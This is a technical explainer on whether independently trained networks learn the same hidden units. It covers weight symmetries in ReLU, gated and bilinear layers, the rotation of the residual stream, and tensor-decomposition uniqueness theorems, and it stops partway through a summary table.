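# Matching hidden units across independently trained networks

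## The question and the networks it concerns

A neural network computes its output in layers. A typical layer multiplies an input vector by a matrix of learned weights, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The vector between the two multiplications holds the layer's hidden activations. Each coordinate of that vector, together with its incoming and outgoing weights, is a hidden unit, or neuron. A layer in a language model usually has thousands of them.

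Two networks with the same architecture, trained from different random weights, often perform about equally well even though their weight matrices look nothing alike. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether such networks had learned radically different features or largely the same ones, and they coined the term "convergent learning" for the case where the features agree. The most literal way to pursue this question is to match hidden units, which means checking whether one network has a unit that does the same job as, say, unit 17 in the other. The match would rarely be unit 17 again, because the numbering of units within a layer has no effect on what the layer computes.

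Two runs count as independent here if each started from its own random draw of weights. The order of the training data usually differs too. For example, *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) compared networks with separate initialisations and separate batch orders. The data itself may be the same or different. The architecture stays fixed, meaning the number of layers, their widths and the form of the nonlinear step. A model fine-tuned from another does not count as independent, because it starts with the other's units and any match between them is unsurprising.

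### Three kinds of layer

The nonlinear step comes in three forms that matter here. Let $x$ be the layer's input vector. $W$ and $V$ are weight matrices with one row per hidden unit, and $P$ is the down-projection, the matrix that turns hidden activations into the layer's output $y$. The function $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Without the constant bias terms, the hidden activations $h$ are:

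$$\text{ordinary MLP:}\qquad h = \sigma(Wx)$$

$$\text{gated layer:}\qquad h = \sigma(Wx)\odot(Vx)$$

$$\text{bilinear layer:}\qquad h = (Wx)\odot(Vx)$$

In all three cases the output is $y = Ph$. If $w_i$ and $v_i$ are the $i$-th rows of $W$ and $V$, the activation of unit $i$ is $\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$ in an ordinary multilayer perceptron (MLP), $\sigma(w_i\cdot x)\,(v_i\cdot x)$ in a gated layer and $(w_i\cdot x)(v_i\cdot x)$ in a bilinear one. The unit adds its activation times $p_i$, the $i$-th column of $P$, to the output.

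In a gated layer, $Wx$ is the gate branch and $Vx$ the value branch. Engineers more often call $V$ the up projection, and *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) uses both terms, "up projection" for the matrix and "value branch" for what it supplies. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) set out this family of layers in its current form. The original gated linear unit, which Shazeer credits to Dauphin and colleagues, applies a sigmoid to the gate. Replacing the sigmoid with ReLU, GELU or Swish gives ReGLU, GEGLU and SwiGLU, and removing it gives the bilinear layer, which goes back to Mnih and Hinton in 2007. The Swish in SwiGLU, also called SiLU, is $z/(1+e^{-z})$. It is close to $z$ for large positive $z$ and close to zero for large negative $z$, so a strongly negative gate almost switches the unit off, whatever the value branch outputs.

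A unit in an ordinary MLP has one input vector and one output vector, while a gated unit has a gate vector, a linear input vector and an output vector, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains. A gated unit's counterpart in another network therefore has to match it on all three. A unit with nearly the same gate vector could have an unrelated linear input or output vector, which would make it a partial match at best.

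Most current language models use gated layers. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated variant and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it; *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. Google's Gemma models use GEGLU. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) compares Solar Open with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen-3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 and finds that SiLU is the only component common to all of them.

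Ordinary MLPs with ReLU or GELU were standard in early transformers, and they have not quite disappeared. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a language model with squared ReLU in its expert layers, the parallel feed-forward blocks among which a router chooses for each token. Its successor Nemotron 3.5 Lightning probably has the same activation: according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the developers started it from the Nano base weights and kept nearly all of Nano's settings. (That also makes the two models a good example of a pair that are not independent runs.)

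Bilinear layers are used mostly in research. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained them in small image classifiers and in language models of 6, 12 and 16 layers. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) uses them for theory, as the simplest gated variant. They appeal to researchers because every output is a sum of products of pairs of inputs, so linear algebra can describe the whole layer. Any drop in performance seems small. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers reached the same loss as SwiGLU when trained for the same time, and a marginally worse loss when trained on the same amount of data. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, cautioned that Shazeer's favourable comparison used models of only about 120 million parameters,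 and that he knew of no test at larger scale.

### Three possible answers

We can feed the same ten thousand inputs to two independently trained networks and record each network's activations in a table, with one row per input and one column per hidden unit.

If the networks agree at the unit level, the two tables become nearly identical after reordering the second table's columns, rescaling some of them, and flipping a few signs where the architecture permits it. For example, column 17 in the first table might be high on inputs that contain a date and near zero elsewhere, and column 302 in the second might rise and fall on the same rows.

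Subspace agreement is looser. Suppose the inputs are pictures of a single dot. The first network has one unit for the dot's horizontal position and one for its vertical position, while the second has a unit for each diagonal. If the two positions vary independently and by equal amounts, every pair of units across the networks has a correlation of about 0.71 in absolute value, which looks like a mediocre match. But each diagonal column is proportional to a sum or a difference of the first network's two columns, so the two pairs of units span the same plane and carry the same information. The groups can also differ in size. Li and colleagues imagined one network covering a subspace of human faces with six units and another covering it with five.

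If the networks do not agree, the second table has columns that no weighted sum of the first table's columns can reproduce. For example, two classifiers might label huskies with the same accuracy, one using units for ear shape and the other using units for snow in the background.

In a real layer, some units may have single counterparts in another run, others may correspond only as groups, and the rest may have no equivalent. Li and colleagues' definition of convergent learning allows for a mixture, since it includes both features that are individually similar across networks and subsets of features that span similar low-dimensional spaces. The answer for any given layer is therefore the proportion of units of each kind, which depends on how close a match the investigator requires.

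Other authors make the same distinction in different terms. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) call the alignment between two layers weak when an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) transforms one layer's activations into the other's, and strong when individual axes match up to rescaling. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) contrasts a "convergent basis hypothesis", that the axes of separately trained networks are non-randomly related, with an "arbitrary basis hypothesis", that they are not.

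### What depends on the answer

Interpretability research tries to explain what a network does in terms of its internal parts, so it needs to know what those parts are. Hidden units are the obvious candidates because they are already listed and countable. If the same units recur across training runs, that is a reason to treat them as natural parts. Researchers could then learn something about the architecture and the data from a careful description of one neuron, and others could look for the same neuron in their own models. If only the subspaces recur, the choice of axes within each subspace is partly an accident of the run. A description of a single neuron might still be accurate, but only for one set of weights, and the subspace would be worth cataloguing rather than the individual units that span it.

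The right choice of analysis methods depends on whether a network's coordinates are arbitrary or special. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out that if coordinates are arbitrary, methods that read single neurons recover no more information from them than from random directions, while methods that ignore coordinates, such as similarity scores that stay the same under any rotation, miss real structure if the coordinates are special.

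Recurrence is also close to what some researchers mean by a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses a working definition of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Under that definition, a neuron that appears in only one run is weak evidence for a feature.

A unit can recur across networks without being intelligible, since it could respond to the same jumble of unrelated inputs in every run. De Varda and colleagues separate the two claims. Testing whether an axis reappears across systems requires no notion of meaning, but testing whether it lines up with something like sentiment or grammatical number requires an outside target to compare it with. A unit can also be useful without recurring. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that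 MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations in terms of a longer list of rarely active features. Someone auditing a single model can use that result whether or not the same neurons exist in a retrained copy, but they have to start the audit again when the model is retrained.

### Privileged bases

There is a theoretical reason to expect single units to matter in some layers and not in others. A basis is a set of axes for describing a vector, and it is privileged if the architecture or training makes features tend to line up with those axes.

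The clearest case of an unprivileged basis is a network without any nonlinearity, such as Brown and colleagues' two-layer example $f(x) = W_2W_1x$. If any orthogonal matrix $O$ rotates the hidden vector and the next layer undoes the rotation, the function is unchanged, because $W_2O^{-1}OW_1x = W_2W_1x$. A hidden unit in such a network could therefore stand for any direction without changing the network's output.

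An elementwise nonlinearity blocks this. ReLU, which is $\max(0,z)$, bends at zero along its own coordinate. The sum $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is a surface of flat pieces with creases along the lines $x_1=0$ and $x_2=0$. Rotating the two units moves the creases and so changes the function. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if affine maps relate two networks exactly at two adjacent layers, then every unit whose crease the data cross, and whose outgoing weights are not zero, must have its own counterpart in the other network. The theorem depends heavily on that exact affine relation. They derive it for earlier layers from agreement at the last one, but only for sufficiently minimal networks on sufficiently hard tasks, and a trained network with many spare units may not qualify. The main results also concern ReLU and softplus, a smooth version of it.

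Brown and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They applied a random rotation to a layer just before its nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained everything above it, then repeated the process one layer at a time, moving up the network. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. So the axes matter in that network, but different runs may still settle on different axes. Brown and colleagues therefore distinguish a privileged basis, whose axes matter within a network, from a convergent one, which is shared across runs. A privileged basis also does not guarantee that features line up with neurons, since a network may store more features than it has neurons and spread each feature over several of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues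 call it a minimal condition for the question of alignment to make sense.

A network can have privileged axes even when its architecture favours none. The architecture of a transformer treats all axes of the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, alike. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) noted in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that the axes are nevertheless special in practice. They tentatively attributed this to the Adam optimiser, which normalises its updates separately for each dimension.

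Gated layers look more like the ReLU case than the linear one, because the gate branch passes through an elementwise nonlinearity that gives each unit a smooth bend around $w_i\cdot x = 0$. But the layer multiplies the gate's output by a second linear function of the input, the value branch, so a theorem about layers of the form $\sigma(Wx)$ does not automatically apply.

A bilinear layer has no activation function, but it multiplies its two linear branches, $a$ and $b$, coordinate by coordinate, so rotating the branches can change what its units compute. Rotating both by 45 degrees, for example, turns the first of two units into $\tfrac12(a_1+a_2)(b_1+b_2)$, which contains the cross terms $a_1b_2$ and $a_2b_1$ that neither original unit had. Sharkey remarks that linear transformations imply no privileged basis, and that the choice of directions in which to describe such a layer will therefore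 always be somewhat arbitrary. This is true of the weight matrices $W$ and $V$ taken one at a time, but the coordinate-by-coordinate product of the branches depends on the basis.

However, different products can have the same sum. For example, an output that adds two units computing $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ could equally add two units computing $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$, or the squares of the coordinates along any other pair of perpendicular axes. Two runs could therefore compute this output perfectly and have no unit in common. Each additional output the layer must build from the same units can narrow the choice, but whether only one set of units remains depends on the weights.

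## Removing differences that do not change what a layer computes

Some differences between two runs' weights have no effect on any output, and a comparison that counts them can miss units that are the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a functional symmetry as a transformation of the weights that preserves the network's output for every input. It also describes weaker symmetries, which preserve only the loss or only the outputs on certain data. Matching requires functional symmetries, because a transformation that preserves the outputs on one dataset may change them on another.

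Networks from two independent runs almost never compute exactly the same function, so no symmetry will turn one into the other. But an investigator can still use the symmetries to decide which differences to discard before measuring how similar the networks are.

### Order, scale, sign and swap

Renumbering a layer's units only reorders the terms of the sum $y=\sum_i h_i\,p_i$, so the output stays the same as long as each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. Even ten units can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. If $\Pi$ is a permutation matrix, the renumbered gated layer has weights $\Pi W$, $\Pi V$ and $P\Pi^\top$. Lau and Su (2026), in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, prove that the output is unchanged for SwiGLU and note that the same holds for the other gated variants, provided the gate and value rows move together. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025),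 in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, conjecture that moving the gate rows alone generally changes the output.

The permitted changes of scale depend on the nonlinearity. For ReLU and any $c>0$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w\cdot x)\,\tfrac1c\,p=\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)\,p .$$

The scaling factor $c$ cannot be negative, because that would turn the unit on for inputs where it used to be off. With squared ReLU, multiplying the input weights $w$ by $c$ multiplies the activation by $c^2$, so the output vector must be divided by $c^2$ to compensate. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) points out that GELU does not allow this kind of rescaling.

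In a SwiGLU unit, the activation is proportional to the value branch, so a factor there cancels against the output vector:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(w\cdot x)\,(c\,v\cdot x)\,\tfrac1c\,p=\mathrm{SiLU}(w\cdot x)\,(v\cdot x)\,p .$$

Kim and *Same Function, Different Gradients* state this for positive $c$. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) allows any invertible diagonal matrix, so each unit can have its own nonzero factor. Setting $c=-1$ flips the signs of both the value and output vectors. Any bias in the value branch takes the same factor.

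The gate vector has no such freedom. Doubling the gate's input from 1 to 2 raises SiLU from 0.73 to 1.76, a factor of 2.41, while doubling it from −1 to −2 changes SiLU from −0.27 to −0.24, a factor of 0.89. No single correction to the value or output vector could undo both. (In ReGLU the gate is a ReLU, so a positive factor on the gate vector does cancel.)

A bilinear unit permits the most. For any three factors $a$, $b$ and $c$,

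$$(a\,w\cdot x)(b\,v\cdot x)\,c\,p=abc\,(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)\,p ,$$

so the unit computes the same thing whenever $abc=1$. Two of the factors can be negative, which flips the signs of any two of the three vectors. The order of multiplication does not matter either, so $w$ and $v$ can change places. They can do so in one unit and not in its neighbour, which means that the label "gate" or "value" has no meaning in a bilinear layer.

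| Layer | Rescaling of one unit | Sign flips | Swap of $w$ and $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $(cw,\ p/c)$ with $c>0$ | none | does not apply |
| GELU | none | none | does not apply |
| SwiGLU | $(w,\ cv,\ p/c)$ with $c\neq0$ | $v$ and $p$ together | no |
| Bilinear | $(aw,\ bv,\ cp)$ with $abc=1$ | any two of $w$, $v$, $p$ | yes |

These rescalings are harmless only after training has finished. Kim took a checkpoint of a model with 123.8 million parameters, rescaled its matrix pairs reciprocally and resumed training. The validation loss barely changed at the restart, but the final perplexity was 3.78 points worse than that of an unedited control. The optimiser's steps had become too small for the enlarged matrices and too large for the shrunken ones. It is therefore safer to rescale a copy of the weights when comparing networks.

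### Why hidden units cannot rotate

In a purely linear network, the next matrix can undo any invertible mixing of the hidden units, including a rotation. Lau and Su identify two obstacles to rotating the units of a gated layer by an orthogonal matrix $Q$. The nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, so in general $\sigma(Qz)\neq Q\sigma(z)$. The layer also multiplies its branches coordinate by coordinate, so in general $(Qa)\odot(Qb)\neq Q(a\odot b)$.

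The second obstacle remains even in a bilinear layer, because the output matrix cannot remove the cross terms that a rotation creates. Suppose the branches of a two-unit layer are $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,1)$ on some input. Both products are zero, and so is the layer's output. Rotating both branches by 45 degrees changes the products to $-0.5$ and $0.5$, and reversing the rotation at the output gives 0.71 times the second unit's output vector instead of zero.

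Some nonlinearities commute with rotation. Zhao and colleagues give the example of radial networks, whose activation function multiplies the whole hidden vector by a number that depends only on the vector's length. Rotation preserves length, so rotating the vector before the activation gives the same result as rotating it afterward.

### Symmetries that depend on the weights

The table covers symmetries that exist for all weight values. Particular weight values can create additional symmetries, which *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) calls accidental. For example, if two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their output vectors matters, so dividing that sum between them differently doesn't change what the layer computes. One run may then have a single unit where the other has two partial copies, and a one-to-one matching will leave one copy unmatched.

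Dead units, which output zero for every input, can also have different weights but compute the same function. Zhao and colleagues cite a ReLU unit with one input, $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax+b)$, which outputs zero everywhere both for $a=0,\ b=0$ and for $a=0,\ b=-1$. No rescaling turns one setting into the other, so comparing the weights of such units is pointless.

SwiGLU has a less obvious exception, which follows from the identity $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)-\mathrm{SiLU}(-z)=z$. If two units have gate vectors $w$ and $-w$, the same value vector $v$, and output vectors $p$ and $-p$, their contributions add up to $(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)\,p$, which is a bilinear unit. The pair can therefore exchange $w$ and $v$, or rescale its gates, although neither unit could do so alone. Training would rarely produce an exact pair, but an approximate one is conceivable.

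It is hard to know whether a list of symmetries is complete. Zhao and colleagues report proofs that, under certain conditions, two sets of weights for a tanh network compute the same function only if reordering units and flipping signs can turn one set into the other. ReLU networks can have additional, hidden symmetries, which seem to be less common in wide networks and more common in deep ones. Zhu and colleagues say they cannot list all the transformations that preserve the output of any nontrivial deep model. Bilinear layers also allow recombinations of several units at once, which need separate treatment. If two units still don't match after the standard corrections, that is therefore good evidence that the units differ, but it does not prove that their layers compute different things.

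### The rotation freedom of the residual stream

So far we have assumed that the input $x$ has the same coordinates in both runs, which is true for a layer that reads pixels directly. In the deeper layers of an ordinary network, the coordinates of $x$ are the hidden units of the layer below, so the investigator first has to apply that layer's reordering and rescaling to the incoming weights. The problem is worse in a transformer, because the MLP reads from the residual stream, whose coordinates can differ between runs by a rotation.

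Before an MLP reads the stream, most current language models apply RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The gains create a small symmetry of their own. As Shirodkar (2026) notes in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, a network can multiply one gain by a factor and divide the matching column of the next weight matrix by the same factor. Multiplying the gains into $W$ and $V$ once and for all removes this ambiguity. What remains of RMSNorm depends on the vector's direction and length but not on the choice of axes, so for any orthogonal matrix $R$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection)

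$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Rx)=R\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x).$$

Now rotate everything that the network writes to the stream, including the token embeddings and the outputs of every attention and MLP layer, and rotate every vector with which it reads from the stream. For an MLP unit this means replacing $w_i$, $v_i$ and $p_i$ with $Rw_i$, $Rv_i$ and $Rp_i$. If $\hat x$ is the normalised stream, then

$$(Rw_i)\cdot(R\hat x)=w_i\cdot\hat x ,$$

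and the same holds for $v_i$. Every hidden activation stays as it was, and so does the model's final output, although nearly every weight has changed. Li and Shen add that the network can also multiply everything it writes by one positive number, since the normalisation divides it out again. Older transformers use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates as well. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm by moving the subtraction and the gains into the neighbouring linear layers, after which the same argument applies.

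This makes comparing weights directly almost meaningless. Suppose the second model is the first with its 4,096-dimensional stream randomly rotated. Every unit has a perfect counterpart, but the cosine between a unit's gate vector and its counterpart's will typically be within a few hundredths of zero, as it would be for two unrelated vectors.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found special axes in trained transformers, but there is no reason to expect axis 200 in one run to correspond to axis 200 in a separately initialised run. The two runs therefore still can't be compared axis by axis. At best, special axes would make the unknown rotation between them simpler, for example a reordering with some sign changes.

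All layers of a model share the same residual stream, so each pair of models requires only one rotation, not one per layer. Algorithms described in the section on aligning transformers can estimate this rotation from the weights. Without it, an investigator can still compare angles within each run, such as the angle between a unit's gate and value vectors, because $(Rw_i)\cdot(Rv_i)=w_i\cdot v_i$. But many unrelated units can have the same angle, so comparing angles can rule out a match more easily than it can establish one.

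Comparing activations avoids the problem because, as the equation above shows, the rotation cancels before it reaches a hidden unit. An investigator can therefore run two networks on the same inputs and compare their hidden activations directly. Zhu and colleagues do this with language models, using the same passages of text for both and comparing the gate and value branches separately. The method does not work for the stream itself, whose coordinates do rotate. It also misses some differences between hidden units. A unit's activation does not depend on its output vector, so two units can rise and fall together on every input and still write unrelated vectors to the stream. Units that differ only on inputs missing from the sample will also look the same.

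### Preparing two runs for comparison

The symmetries translate into a short procedure for the weights of each layer.

1. Multiply the normalisation gains into $W$ and $V$. In a transformer, estimate the rotation between the two residual streams and apply it to one model. Set aside dead units, and merge exact duplicates by adding their output vectors.
2. Normalise the scale of each unit. In a ReLU layer, divide $w$ by its length and multiply $p$ by the same number. In SwiGLU, do this with $v$ and leave $w$ alone. In a bilinear layer, do it with both $w$ and $v$.
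3. Fix the signs by a rule, or use a score that ignores them.
4. In a bilinear layer, compare each pair of units in both orders, $w$ with $w$ and $v$ with $v$, then $w$ with $v$ and $v$ with $w$, and keep the better result.
5. Treat $w$, $v$ and $p$ as one object throughout, so that a single reordering applies to all three.

Normalising every vector in the second step would discard information, because some lengths affect what the layer computes. Shirodkar observes that the ratio between the sizes of a pair of ReLU weight matrices is arbitrary, while the product of their sizes affects the function. For a single unit, the procedure moves that product into the length of $p$, so setting that length to one as well would erase the unit's strength. The length of a SwiGLU gate vector also matters, because it controls how sharply the gate switches. An equally valid choice for SwiGLU is to give $v$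 and $p$ the same length. Kim proves that a pair of nonzero matrices has exactly one such balanced version under positive rescaling, and the same formula works for one unit at a time.

Flipping the signs of both the value vector $v$ and the output vector $p$ doesn't change what a SwiGLU unit computes, so a similarity score should ignore such flips. Multiplying the cosine for $v$ by the cosine for $p$ does this, since the flip changes both signs and leaves the product unchanged. For a bilinear unit, the product must also include the cosine for the gate vector. A rule such as "make the largest entry of $v$ positive" is less reliable, because it can give opposite signs in two runs if two entries are almost equally large. Taking the absolute value of each cosine separately is too lenient. It would treat two SwiGLU units as identical if they had the same gate and value vectors but opposite output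 vectors, even though they do opposite things.

The last step is needed because a gated unit and its counterpart have to match on all three vectors. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) therefore searches for one permutation per SwiGLU layer and applies it to the gate, value and output weights.

Most of this normalization is unnecessary when units are matched by their activations. Positive rescaling doesn't change the correlation between two units, and flipping a sign doesn't change its absolute value, though the sign must then be checked against the output vectors. In SwiGLU, the raw size of the gate branch is also comparable across runs, since no symmetry rescales it.

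A small bilinear example shows what the preparation can recover. Each of two runs has one unit with two inputs and a single output:

| | $w$ | $v$ | $p$ | Computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | $(2,0)$ | $(0,3)$ | $1$ | $(2x_1)(3x_2)=6x_1x_2$ |
| Run B | $(0,-1)$ | $(-6,0)$ | $1$ | $(-x_2)(-6x_1)=6x_1x_2$ |

The two runs compute the same function, but the cosine between their $w$ vectors is 0, and so is the cosine between their $v$ vectors. Normalising the scale gives $w=(1,0)$, $v=(0,1)$, $p=6$ for run A and $w=(0,-1)$, $v=(-1,0)$, $p=6$ for run B, and the cosines are still 0. Flipping both signs in run B gives $w=(0,1)$ and $v=(1,0)$, and swapping these two vectors reproduces run A exactly. Rescaling alone would not have revealed the match without the swap.

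In a SwiGLU layer, the same weights would give two units that compute different functions. At $x_1=x_2=1$, run A's unit would output $3\,\mathrm{SiLU}(2)\approx5.28$ and run B's would output $-6\,\mathrm{SiLU}(-1)\approx1.61$, so a swap that is correct for a bilinear layer would produce a false match here. In the bilinear layer, activations recorded from the two units on the same inputs would have had a correlation of 1 without any preparation.

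## When a bilinear layer's function determines its hidden units

For some bilinear layers, two runs that compute exactly the same function must have the same hidden units, after correcting for order, scale, sign and swaps. A missing match would then prove that the two functions differ. For other layers, many different sets of units produce the same outputs, so two runs can fail to match because training stopped at different sets. Algebra can often be used to distinguish these cases, because a bilinear layer is a table of numbers with three indices, and known theorems give conditions under which such a table splits into simple pieces in only one way.

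### The layer as a sum of rank-one terms

Let the layer have $m$ hidden units. Multiplying out the products gives, for the $k$-th output,

$$y_k=\sum_{i=1}^m p_{ki}\,(w_i\cdot x)(v_i\cdot x)=\sum_{j,l}T_{kjl}\,x_jx_l,\qquad T=\sum_{i=1}^m p_i\otimes w_i\otimes v_i .$$

The table $T$ is a third-order tensor. The symbol $\otimes$ means that each entry of a term is the product of one entry from each of the three vectors, so $T_{kjl}=\sum_i p_{ki}w_{ij}v_{il}$. A nonzero tensor that can be written as a single such term has rank one, and a decomposition of $T$ into the fewest possible terms is a canonical polyadic, or CP, decomposition. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014), in *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL*, call a CP decomposition unique if any other differs only in the order of the terms and in the scaling of the vectors within each term, with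 their product unchanged. The previous section described the same reorderings and rescalings for a bilinear layer.

The layer's function does not fix all of $T$, however. Since $x_jx_l=x_lx_j$, only the sum $T_{kjl}+T_{klj}$ affects the output. Pearce and colleagues express this through the interaction matrix, the matrix of the quadratic form that the layer computes for one output direction $u$. Its antisymmetric part always contributes zero, which leaves

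$$Q_u=\sum_{i=1}^m (u\cdot p_i)\,\tfrac12\left(w_iv_i^\top+v_iw_i^\top\right).$$

Averaging $T_{kjl}$ and $T_{klj}$ gives the symmetrised tensor, $S$. Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when they have the same $S$, even if their tensors $T$ differ. Swapping $w$ and $v$ in one unit, for instance, changes $T$ but leaves $S$ alone. (RMSNorm doesn't weaken this, because the values of a quadratic form on a sphere determine it everywhere.)

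### Kruskal's condition

The best-known uniqueness result is a theorem by J. B. Kruskal. It uses the k-rank of a set of vectors, which is the largest number $k$ such that every $k$ vectors in the set are linearly independent. Ordinary rank only requires that some $k$ of them be independent. If two units in a layer of thousands have parallel gate vectors, the k-rank of the gate vectors is 1, however high the rank of $W$.

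Write $k_W$, $k_V$ and $k_P$ for the k-ranks of the gate, value and output vectors. The CP decomposition of $T$ is unique if

$$k_W+k_V+k_P\ \ge\ 2m+2 .$$

*Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) gives a geometric proof. The condition is sufficient but not necessary in general. It is also hard to check on real weights because, as Domanov and De Lathauwer note, computing a k-rank is combinatorial.

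Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution don't need checking, because their k-ranks are as large as the dimensions allow. If the input and the output both have dimension $d$ and there are more than $d$ units, all three k-ranks equal $d$. The condition becomes $3d\ge 2m+2$, or $m\le\tfrac32d-1$, which is also the range that *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) gives. For $d=4096$, the maximum is 6,143 units. A transformer layer of that dimension usually has between about 11,000 and 16,000 hidden units, which is more than Kruskal's condition covers.

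There is a second problem, which would remain even in a narrow layer. Kruskal's theorem concerns $T$, and the function determines only $S$. A two-unit example, which is not taken from the literature but is easy to check, shows that the difference matters. Both of these layers compute $y_1=x_1^2$ and $y_2=x_2^2$:

| | First unit | Its output vector | Second unit | Its output vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
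| Layer A | $x_1\cdot x_1$ | $(1,0)$ | $x_2\cdot x_2$ | $(0,1)$ |
| Layer B | $x_1\cdot x_1$ | $(1,1)$ | $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)$ | $(0,-1)$ |

In layer B the second output is $x_1^2-(x_1^2-x_2^2)=x_2^2$, as required. Layer A's three k-ranks are all 2, and $2+2+2=2\cdot2+2$, so it satisfies Kruskal's condition and its tensor $T$ has only one decomposition. Layer B has a different $T$ with the same symmetric part, and no rescaling or swap turns its second unit into either unit of layer A.

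Kruskal's theorem also cannot be applied to $S$ directly. In $S$, each unit becomes two rank-one terms, one with $w_i$ before $v_i$ and one with the order reversed. The two terms share an output vector, so the k-rank of the output vectors is 1. With $2m$ terms, the condition requires the k-ranks to sum to at least $4m+2$, but they sum to at most $1+2m+2m = 4m+1$, so the condition fails for every layer.

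### Theorems that fit the symmetrised tensor

The remedy is to treat each unit as a single term of $S$, made of an output vector combined with a symmetric matrix of rank at most two. *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2018) studies sums of terms of this type, with matrices of any fixed rank in place of single pairs of vectors. If such a decomposition is unique, it gives the products $(w_i\cdot x)(v_i\cdot x)$, and a product of two linear functions factors in only one way up to scale and order. The only remaining ambiguity would then be the symmetries already listed for bilinear layers.

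One of the results they collect requires all $2m$ input vectors to be linearly independent, but requires only that no two output vectors be parallel. The units are then unique, and an eigenvalue computation can find them. Linear independence requires $m\le d/2$. Layer A above fails this condition because the two input vectors of a squared unit are the same.

Another of their results extends Kruskal's condition to blocks. Treat $w_i$ and $v_i$ as a pair, and let $k'$ be the largest number such that any $k'$ pairs together consist of linearly independent vectors. If the $m$ output vectors are linearly independent and

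$$k_P+2k'\ \ge\ 2m+2,$$

the decomposition is unique. For random weights with $d$ even, $d$ outputs and at least $d/2$ units, $k_P=m$ and $k'=d/2$, so the condition holds up to $m=d-2$. That covers the right object but even fewer units than Kruskal's bound of $1.5d$.

Theorems on generic uniqueness cover many more hidden units than Kruskal's condition does. A property is generic if it holds for all weights except a set of measure zero, so random weights have it with probability one. The 2014 paper by Domanov and De Lathauwer lists a bound of roughly $d^2/3$ units for a general $d\times d\times d$ tensor. For small tensors, computer checks have confirmed generic uniqueness nearly up to the limit given by counting parameters. For example, a $10\times10\times10$ tensor has a unique decomposition for up to 35 generic terms, while Kruskal's condition covers at most 14.

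These bounds again concern $T$ and cannot simply be applied to $S$. They assume that $W$, $V$ and $P$ are drawn independently, but in $S$ the same vectors appear in both input positions, and tensors with that symmetry form a set of measure zero among all tensors. The generic bounds in the 2018 paper have the same limitation, since they assume blocks without symmetry.

A more general theorem, from *Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties* (Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti, 2023), does apply. It covers sums of elements from almost any family of simple objects that a sufficiently rich group of transformations maps to itself. If each element has $N$ free parameters and the sums lie in a space of dimension $D$, then a sum of up to about $D/N-N$ generic elements has a unique decomposition into such elements, as long as a technical condition on tangent spaces also holds. The paper works out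 several families, including squared units with many outputs, but not products of two different linear functions with many outputs.

A bilinear unit with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs has $3d$ weights, but rescaling makes two of them redundant, so $N=3d-2$. The symmetrised tensor $S$ has $D=d\cdot d(d+1)/2$ free entries. With two or more outputs, a unit's tangent space determines both its output vector and its product, so the technical condition holds. The decomposition is therefore unique for up to roughly $d^2/6-3d$ units. The paper's theorem is stated for complex numbers, but a decomposition that is unique among complex ones is also unique among real ones. The bound can't be improved by much, because $m$ units have $m(3d-2)$ free parameters, and beyond about $d^2/6$ units these outnumber the free entries of $S$.

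| Result | What it covers | Units, for $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs | At $d=4096$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruskal's condition | $T$ | $1.5d-1$ | 6,143 |
| Generic bound for general tensors | $T$ | about $d^2/3$ | 5.6 million |
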